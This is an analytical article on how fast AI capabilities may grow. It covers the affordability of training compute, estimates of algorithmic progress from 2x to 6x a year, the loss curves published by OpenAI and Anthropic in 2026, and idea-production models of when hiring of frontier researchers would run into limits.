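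Nesov considers the 2028 system borderline plausible, but thinks nobody will pay for the 2030 one unless AI has become far more capable. Computing power for training would then grow only as fast as chips improve, at about 1.4x a year, and Nesov projects that repeating this decade's scaling would take until 2050.

Commenters on the post pointed out that AI chips are sold at very high margins, which would probably shrink if demand grew more slowly. The same money would then buy more computing. Nesov replied that removing the margins entirely would cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%. This one-time saving would be worth a little under three years of chip improvement.

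Economic models can give a very different answer. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, simulates how investment in AI affects the world economy. One part of the model converts investment into effective compute, a second converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do, and a third calculates the effect on output, consumption and further investment (*GATE*, 2025). The model then finds the path of investment that gives a typical household the most benefit over time.

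The model's recommended investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The four companies actually spent about a sixtieth of that. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) attributes the high figure mostly to the value of full automation. If full automation is worth roughly the world's $50 trillion wage bill each year, achieving it one year sooner could repay the $25 trillion twice over.

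Potlogea and Ho tested whether more cautious assumptions would remove the gap. They first accounted for the share of the benefit from a company's AI research that goes to its rivals and customers. This barely changed investment in the first year. They then added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far above anything companies have tried.

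They do not treat the figure as a forecast. The model also predicted that the world economy would grow 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. They say they cannot fully explain why real investment is so much lower. Possible reasons include fear of regulation or heavy taxes, the difficulty of automating physical work, and investors knowing something that the model leaves out.

The supply chain is another reason to doubt that anyone could have spent the money well. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $25 trillion would pay for 500 gigawatts of data centres in one year, which would need about 20 times as many chips as the world made in 2026. Most of the extra money would have gone to higher prices.

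Nesov's and GATE's figures conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different assumptions. Nesov describes what happens if AI does not become a transformative commercial success, while GATE assumes that more compute fairly dependably leads to more automation, and so to much greater output. Spending 10% or more of GDP on AI could be a good investment if GATE's assumption holds. But if AI stays unreliable at long, poorly defined work, extra compute will bring in less and less revenue, and investors will have good reason to stop well before 10%.

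They also differ on how investors behave. GATE's planner can base its spending on benefits decades ahead, but a real company has to persuade lenders and shareholders, who want revenue within a few years and may sell after one bad quarter. Even an investment that would eventually pay for itself might therefore go unfunded for several years.

Since 2025, Nesov's 2028 system has come to look affordable. It would cost $140 billion, about what Meta, the smallest spender of the four companies, plans to invest in 2026 alone. The $770 billion system would cost more than all four companies' combined capital spending in 2026. If their spending keeps growing 1.8x a year, they will average nearly $2 trillion each in 2030, and one of them could build such a system with about 40% of its budget for that year. If it grows 1.35x a year, they will average just over $600 billion each, which is less than the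 system would cost.

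## How fast algorithms improve and whether the gains are slowing

If investors stop paying for ever larger training systems, AI progress will depend more on better algorithms. Published estimates of algorithmic progress for language models range from about 2x to 6x a year. A developer whose training runs stayed the same size would need about three and a half years to gain 12x in effective compute at the low end, and about 17 months at the high end. These estimates come from years when training runs were growing fast, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth.

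### Turning scores into a yearly rate

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers collect models whose performance, training compute and release date they know or can estimate, then fit an equation such as

score = a + b · log10(C) + k · t

Here C is training compute and t is the date in years. A tenfold increase in compute adds b points if methods stay the same, and models gain k points each year at the same compute. Algorithms therefore improve by a factor of 10^(k/b) per year.

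Suppose model A took 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 50% on a test. Model B, released a year later, took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 64%. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 14 points, A's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match B. B used 4 × 10^25, so algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient in a year.

The answer depends heavily on b, the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. If b is 10, A's methods would have needed 25 times the compute to match B, and algorithms improved 6.3x. If b is 20, the improvement was only 1.25x. Historical data doesn't give a precise estimate of b, because the largest models are usually also among the newest, so the effects of compute and time are hard to separate.

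Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the starting model. If the first company to reach a score does so with mediocre methods and a huge amount of compute, the next company to reach it will look far more efficient, even if the best methods have barely changed.

### Estimates from 2x to 6x a year

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8x gain in efficiency each year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. The estimate is based on more than 200 evaluations of language models, with performance measured by how well each model predicted standard collections of text.

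The same work put the total gain over the period at about 22,000x. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that total from experiments and could account for 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. They also cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for compute and efficiency rising together in the data might cut estimated progress by about a factor of ten. That would reduce the 22,000x to about 2,200x, or about 2x a year.

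Patel and Han's experiments with public recipes and datasets suggest a similar rate. If their gains from data and model design multiply, the total is 44x between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9x a year. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found a similar rate in image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or 1.7x a year.

The sixfold estimate uses a different measure of performance. Individual benchmarks are useful only for a few years, since early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale. They assumed that each model has a single capability M, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, such that

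expected score = σ(s · (M − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. Capability at the frontier rose 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Comparing capability with training compute gave algorithmic progress of about 6x a year.

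| Estimate | Data | Measure of performance | Algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Over 200 evaluations, 2012 to 2023 | Predicting text | 2.8x (1.8x to 5.3x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | Predicting text | 2.1x |
| Patel and Han | Small models using methods from 2019 to 2025 | Ten fairly easy benchmarks | 1.9x |
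| Ho and colleagues | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | Combined capability | About 6x |

The 2.8x and 6x estimates measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that progress accelerated. The first is based on text prediction, which measures only pretraining, while the second uses benchmark scores, which also reflect everything developers do afterwards, including RL. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run. Spread over three years, a one-off tenfold gain multiplies the annual rate by 2.15, which is enough on its own to raise 2.8x to 6x.

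The sixfold figure also depends on outside estimates of training compute. And a single number leaves out differences between models. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues first experimented with a small modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model keeps track of word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

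They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before Transformers arrived in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Multiplying the separate gains predicted an advantage of 21.7x for the modern model, but the measured advantage was only 7.9x because some improvements partly duplicated others. Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisers (the software that splits text into tokens) brought the total to 76x, far below 22,000x.

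Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared models of different sizes. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, and fitted a scaling law to each design. An older-style Transformer, without four improvements made since 2017, had almost the same slope as the modern one, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly as compute increased. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

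The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on model size. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The difference between the two rules' results is small in small training runs and grows with scale.

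Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives these gains.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a log scale | Larger in bigger runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% | Yes |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% | Yes |
| Everything else they included | 2.6x | 12% | No |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% | |

The total is about 81% of the 22,000x gain on a log scale, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better tokenisers and many small improvements could account for the rest, as could errors in the extrapolation.

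The weak point is the extrapolation, because the curves start from runs of 10^16 FLOP and 1.3 × 10^22 is more than a million times larger. Researchers have also spent much longer learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller. But the Chinchilla figure is calculated on the assumption that developers had followed the older recipe, which is unclear for many models.

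### What happens if training runs stop growing

Measured algorithmic progress can continue after invention stops, because some algorithms' advantage over older ones grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using 4.1x more compute each time. The model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x.

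Those growth rates imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage over the LSTM by about 2.2. If compute grew only 2x a year, the measured advantage would grow 27% a year.

Slower growth in training compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. Suppose algorithms improve 3x a year while training compute grows 4x, and half of the algorithmic gain, on a log scale, depends on runs getting larger. If compute growth falls to 2x, algorithmic progress falls to about 2.3x. The one-half share is only illustrative. Most of the historical scale dependence came from one change of design, and nobody knows how much of the current gain depends on scale.

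Smaller runs might also make good ideas harder to find. An algorithm that helps only at 10^26 FLOP can look useless at 10^22, and a company that cannot afford the larger test may drop it.

Davidson replied in November 2026 that the effect on current estimates is probably small, because companies measure progress every few months. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its best model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so algorithms seem to have improved 3.3x. Part of that gain comes from the larger run. To remove that part, the company should test the 2026 methods on 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x.

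In this example, growth in compute accounts for about a quarter of the measured gain on a log scale. The correction is small because the baseline moves forward each year. The 2025 and 2026 methods both include algorithms from 2020, so the growing advantage of those algorithms over older ones doesn't count as new progress.

The LSTM experiments suggest that Davidson's numbers are reasonable. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies an advantage by 2.2, tripling compute multiplies it by about 1.5. Even if every new algorithm depended on scale as strongly as the Transformer, the 3.3x gain would fall to about 2.3x at constant compute. Most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested did not depend on scale.

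This reply works for year-on-year comparisons inside a company, which Davidson thinks are the source of rumours of tenfold yearly gains. It is a weaker defence of estimates that cover a decade, and it does not show that researchers would keep finding new algorithms at the same rate without larger runs. Two weeks earlier, in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepted that progress might be much slower if companies could no longer reach the scales at which new algorithms start to work. Davidson added that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw no foreseeable bottlenecks, which is some evidence against such a slowdown.

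### The laboratories' loss curves

Developers rarely publish the pretraining loss of their best models, but in November 2026 OpenAI released figures for 13 of them, going back to GPT-3.5. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models typically give the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

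OpenAI's loss curve flattened for a time. According to Cotra and Denain, loss fell by only about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. The size of the acceleration depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as four to ten times.

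An obvious explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. If so, the recent slope is temporarily steep, and the longer average is a better guide. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. That is about twice the rate before 2026 and less than a third of the rate since.

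Larger runs may explain much of the fall. If the model at 0.76 took about as much training compute as GPT-6 Astra, and half of that compute went on pretraining, its pretraining run was about 23 times larger than GPT-4's. With a scaling exponent of 0.05 and a floor on the loss between 0 and 0.5, that increase would lower the loss by 0.06 to 0.13 without better algorithms. The exponent and the floor are guesses, so this shows only that we cannot tell from the curve how much of the fall came from algorithms and how much from compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as proof that pretraining still works, but would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

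The measurements, which rest on a small sample of OpenAI's own code, are also open to doubt. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Newer models train more heavily on code, which could make them look better on this test than on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked this for 19 models that anyone can download. Their losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated, so the choice of code probably matters little, at least for those models.

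Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on December 4, 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, with a sharp drop at the November model. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The companies used different test data, so only the slopes are comparable. Neither curve was flattening in late 2026.

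### Why capability rose while loss stood still

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists several models whose scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, did not change in line with their loss.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
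| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models look like the result of improving the later stages of training while leaving pretraining almost unchanged. The index compiled by Ho and colleagues shows a similar rise, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, scoring 0.41 units above the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The frontier usually takes about nine months to gain that much, and the two models came out eight months apart. Anthropic therefore kept up with the frontier with hardly any improvement in pretraining loss.

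OpenAI's models show that pretraining also matters. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, mostly because its pretraining run was much larger. Going from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points at the same loss.

Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from something other than lower pretraining loss. Among downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability rose 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index after adjusting for loss. The best of these models improved 13.3 points a year overall, so lower loss didn't account for about 52% of the gain (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The same may not hold for the leading companies, whose models are larger and get more RL.

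In a preliminary note, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. This could help explain why benchmark scores did not jump when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. Gains in that skill could have raised scores while loss was flat, and contributed less once loss started falling.

### Claude models under 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train. The same day, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. Since June, the company has recommended that regulators lower their training compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25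 FLOP, because the higher one misses some capable models.

A comparison with GPT-4 supports Kaplan's claim about algorithms. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so a Claude model trained with under 10^26 FLOP used at most five times as much, and it is far more capable. If effective compute had grown at Todd's 12x a year for the three and a half years between the two models, the total gain would be about 6,000x. Compute would account for at most 5x, leaving at least 1,200x for algorithms, or 7.6x a year.

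On those numbers, algorithms contributed about four fifths of the gain on a log scale. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, guesses that they account for 60% or 80% of overall progress. The calculation is only a consistency check, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much effective compute these models represent.

"Algorithms" here includes better data and RL methods, and possibly distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation makes the smaller model look very efficient because its FLOP count leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Vladimir Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's Opus models learned partly from the larger Mythos.

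Nesov also thinks that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, exceeded 10^26 FLOP. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement, which covers only most of its models. Fable is Anthropic's strongest released line, so a few very large runs may have set the capability frontier while models trained with less compute followed. But Anthropic says that some of the models under 10^26 FLOP also advanced the frontier.

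A company can have a large research budget even if its final training run is small. An H100 chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $140 million, about 1.5% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. That spending has been growing about 4x a year, so experiment compute almost certainly grew too. For it to stay flat, research's share of the spending would have had to fall by three quarters each year. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

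Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute among uses. Those figures would show how much experimentation went into each efficient model.

The disclosure also casts doubt on estimates of algorithmic progress that rely on outsiders' compute figures. Nesov had put the original Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and now thinks several later versions were under 10^26. If analysts have overestimated recent models' compute threefold, and that error built up over three years, an estimate of 6x algorithmic progress a year would rise to about 8.7x.

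### Signs of a slowdown

These data show no sign that algorithms were improving more slowly by late 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Larger training runs alone cannot explain that pace, because Claude models reached the frontier on less than 10^26 FLOP.

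Some of the speed may still be temporary. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale reasoning RL, which OpenAI had adopted earlier. Others attribute it to AI systems helping with research. If nostalgebraist is right, both speed-ups were part of the one-off gain from scaling up RL, which has ended.

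A slower rate might take a year or more to show up in the index, since new models arrive every few months and single scores are noisy. It would also be hard to interpret, because the index reflects both algorithms and compute. Davidson's test would separate them. Each year a company would train a model with its newest methods on the previous year's compute, then calculate how many times more compute the older methods would have needed to match it. If that multiple fell from year to year, algorithmic progress would be slowing. Companies could run this test for a small part of their research budgets, and Davidson has asked them to publish the results.

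## How many researchers steady progress needs

Algorithmic progress showed no sign of slowing by late 2026, but AI companies had also been hiring very fast. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, or roughly 1.8x a year. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find, the companies may have needed that growth just to keep progress steady, and they cannot hire at that rate for decades. Depending on the assumptions, frontier developers would run out of qualified people between 2028 and 2044. How much that would slow algorithmic progress depends on whether people or experiments limit research.

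### The idea production function

Economists study this problem with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new discoveries from research effort and existing knowledge. The standard version comes from Charles Jones. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that economies with more researchers should grow faster. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a model that fits the record better.

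Applied to AI, the function is

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods multiply the value of each FLOP, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. R is research input, such as the number of researchers. The constant k sets the units and does not affect the long-run growth rate.

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up discovery. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the rate by only 41%, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

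The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = k · R^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a team of constant size improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If β is between 0 and 1, the team's percentage improvement falls as A grows, but the absolute amount it adds each year rises, so earlier discoveries can still help. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage improvement the same team can make. If β is above 1, the team's absolute gains also shrink.

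Now suppose A grows at a constant rate. The right-hand side must then be constant too, so R^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives the long-run result:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

If research input R grows by a factor of *x* each year, A grows by a factor of *x*^(λ/β). A therefore grows by a constant percentage each year only if research input grows exponentially. If the number of researchers stops growing, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

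If λ/β = 1 and research input grows 80% a year, algorithmic efficiency also grows 80% a year and doubles every 14 months. If growth in research input then falls to 10%, efficiency eventually grows only 10% a year and takes more than seven years to double.

The slowdown is gradual, because the company still has more researchers than ever and new ideas get harder to find only as people find earlier ones. With λ and β both equal to 1, efficiency would rise 62% in the first year after hiring slowed, 42% in the second, 33% in the third and 16% in the tenth.

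The size of the eventual slowdown, relative to the old pace, does not depend on λ/β. If input growth falls from 80% to 10%, growth in R falls to about a sixth of its old rate on a log scale, and growth in A eventually does too. Algorithms that had been improving 3x a year would then improve about 1.2x a year. Predicting a slowdown therefore depends more on knowing which research input counts, and how fast it has been growing, than on knowing the exact value of λ/β.

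### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, growing at a steady 35% a year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Chips kept improving at a constant rate while research effort rose 18-fold. If ideas had not become harder to find, that much effort should have made chips improve up to 18 times faster. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) converts this into a β of about 0.2, assuming λ is 1. For the US economy as a whole, the same assumption gives a β of about 3. Research effort there grew about 5% a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) grew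 1.4%.

The industry spread its 18-fold increase in effort over more than four decades. It needed only about 6% or 7% more researchers each year to sustain 35% annual progress, so λ/β was about 5. AI companies have added staff much faster. At 1.8x a year, a company's staff grows nearly 19-fold in five years.

Some researchers doubt these estimates. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the US data and found only weak evidence that measured research effort affects productivity at all. Both series rise smoothly over time, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 66 yearly observations are about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent ones. A statistical test could not rule out that λ is zero (p = 0.13). If λ were zero, adding researchers would have had no effect, and constant progress despite a growing workforce would not show that ideas had become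 harder to find.

The measure of effort is also crude. Bloom and colleagues divided spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, even though college graduates in 1949 were very different from those in 2015. For chips, research very likely affected transistor density, but the main uncertainty is whose research to count, and a different choice could give a different β.

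### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated λ/β for several kinds of software. Their best data was for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test proposed changes by having versions play each other. The researchers used playing strength to work out how much less computing each version needed to match an earlier one, and they measured research input as the number of tests completed each day.

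The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. Doubling the number of tests would therefore speed up progress by 31%, while each doubling of the program's efficiency would slow further progress by 28%. The estimated ratio of λ to β is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The effect of testing was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the developers may have run more tests when they had promising ideas, which would distort the estimate.

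| Field | Period | Research input | Estimate of λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 2013 to 2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012 to 2022 | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| RL (attempts needed to learn a task) | 2015 to 2019 | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 1997 to 2018 | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
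| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1998 to 2018 | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The ranges for the last four fields are wide because each estimate uses a single figure for efficiency growth over the whole period. Each estimate combines that figure with a very broad initial guess, from 0.03 to 38. The result is sensitive to how that guess is set up, and it also depends on which authors were counted.

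For language models, λ/β can only be estimated more crudely, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year, within the 2x to 6x range of earlier estimates. If research input grew 1.8x a year, like OpenAI's staff, the 2x to 6x range implies a λ/β between 1.2 and 3.

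Those numbers are probably too precise. For Stockfish, efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, so simple division gives 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. Simple division works when growth has settled at its long-run rate. With Stockfish's low λ and 23% input growth, that takes more than a decade, and the data cover only eleven years. Inputs to AI research have grown faster, so the error should be smaller, but recent progress could still be faster than current growth in inputs can sustain.

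### Counting the workforce

OpenAI's hiring seems to have slowed after March 2025. It had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 during 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the Financial Times. That would have returned it to growth of about 1.75x a year. But *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo that The Information updated in July, still gives roughly 4,500. Either OpenAI was behind its plan or the chart's figure was a few months old.

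Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates the median employee has been there for about nine months. If that is right, half the staff joined in those nine months, and if few people left, the company about doubled in size. Anthropic could not keep doubling that fast for long.

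| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, 2021 to March 2025 | 1.8x | 1.2 years |
| OpenAI staff, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.5x | 1.7 years |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff, 2021 to March 2025 | More than 1.3x each | Under 2.5 years |
| Machine-learning papers | 1.4x | 2 years |

The paper count and the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to 2025 come from Todd's article for 80,000 Hours. The paper count draws on a 2022 analysis, so it mostly covers the years before ChatGPT. It also leaves out research that companies keep secret, which now includes much of the work on frontier models.

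Company headcounts overstate the number of researchers because many employees sell products, negotiate contracts or keep services running. OpenAI planned to spread its new jobs across product development, engineering, research and sales. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) covers sales and contract staff as well as technical employees.

Headcounts can also overstate growth in research staff, because sales and support teams usually become a larger part of a company once it has products to sell. To illustrate with invented shares, suppose two thirds of OpenAI's 300 employees did research in 2021, but only a third of its 3,000 did in 2025. Its research staff would have grown from 200 to 1,000, or about 1.5x a year, compared with 1.8x for its total headcount.

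Companies also hire from one another. Palazzolo notes that many of OpenAI's technical staff came from companies with large machine-learning research units, including Google, Nvidia and Meta. A researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI adds to OpenAI's headcount but not to the world's supply of researchers. The move might still speed up progress if OpenAI gives that person more computing power, but the gain would be one-off, like the growth in the leading developers' share of the world's chips.

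Counts of people at a few leading companies tend to grow faster than counts of people in the whole field. Erdil and colleagues point out that this is common in new fields, where narrow measures start from a very low base. The company counts are more relevant if a few companies make most of the important discoveries, but if those companies build on published research, it makes more sense to count the whole field.

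### When hiring would have to slow

Todd notes that the workforce advancing AI capabilities is hard to define, so any count is partly guesswork. OpenAI and Anthropic have nearly 10,000 employees between them. If a third of those do research, and other frontier developers together employ twice as many researchers as these two companies, the total is about 10,000.

If the workforce doubles at regular intervals, the time until it uses up the pool of qualified people is

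doubling time × log2(qualified people / current researchers)

The table starts from 10,000 researchers at the end of 2026. The smallest pool might cover people who already do similar research elsewhere. The middle one would add engineers, physicists and mathematicians who could retrain. The largest would have to include a substantial share of the world's strongest technical workers. All three sizes are assumptions and count only people who would accept a job.

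| Qualified people | Doublings left | Doubling every year | Every two years | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 2 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2032 |
| 160,000 | 4 | End of 2030 | End of 2034 | End of 2038 |
| 640,000 | 6 | End of 2032 | End of 2038 | End of 2044 |

A pool four times larger delays the limit by only two to six years. If there are already 20,000 frontier researchers, the limit arrives one doubling time earlier in every case. The doubling time matters most when the pool is large. With a pool of 640,000 people, lengthening it from one year to three delays the limit by twelve years. But a longer doubling time also means that research input grows more slowly before the limit is reached, by just 26% a year if the doubling time is three years.

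Growth would probably start to slow at least one doubling before these dates, because companies would already have hired half of the qualified people and would need all the rest to double again. Todd expects growth to continue easily until the end of the decade and to start slowing in the early 2030s, unless AI can substitute for researchers by then. The middle pool implies similar timing if the workforce doubles every one to two years.

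Universities can enlarge the pool, though a doctorate takes years. If the middle pool grew 10% a year and the workforce doubled every two years, companies would use up the pool around the end of 2037, three years later than in the table. After that, the workforce could grow only as fast as the pool, at 10% a year.

Fewer entry-level jobs could reduce the supply of experienced researchers. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as its use of AI agents has grown. If other companies do the same, fewer people will get the practical experience that senior research jobs require.

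### Whether later recruits contribute less

Companies presumably try to hire the best people first, so later hires may be less productive. Suppose each person hired during the first doubling of the workforce contributes 70% as much as an original researcher, and each person hired during a later doubling contributes 70% as much as someone hired during the doubling before.

| Doublings | Headcount | Effective researchers | Increase in effective researchers during the doubling |
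|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| 1 | 20,000 | 17,000 | 1.70x |
| 2 | 40,000 | 26,800 | 1.58x |
| 3 | 80,000 | 40,500 | 1.51x |
| 4 | 160,000 | 59,700 | 1.47x |

Headcount grows sixteenfold but research input only sixfold. If the workforce doubled every year and λ/β were 1, long-run algorithmic progress would fall from 2x a year towards 1.5x, well before there was no one left to hire. The 70% figure is invented, and it excludes duplicated work, which λ already covers. A meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns from duplicated work, so the two effects could add up.

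Later recruits may be better than this, because companies cannot identify the best people perfectly and some of the best never get the chance to apply. Jones argues that the world has missed many talented researchers because China and India were poor for so long and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors. As more of these people enter research, average quality might not fall even as the workforce grows.

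Finding overlooked talent can raise the number of good researchers, and better education can make researchers more productive, but neither can continue to do so forever. In an example from Jones, each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, so twenty years make someone about 2.7 times as productive as a person with none. The next generation, with the same twenty years, is no more productive. Researchers' quality would have to grow exponentially to replace growth in their number, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that education can achieve this.

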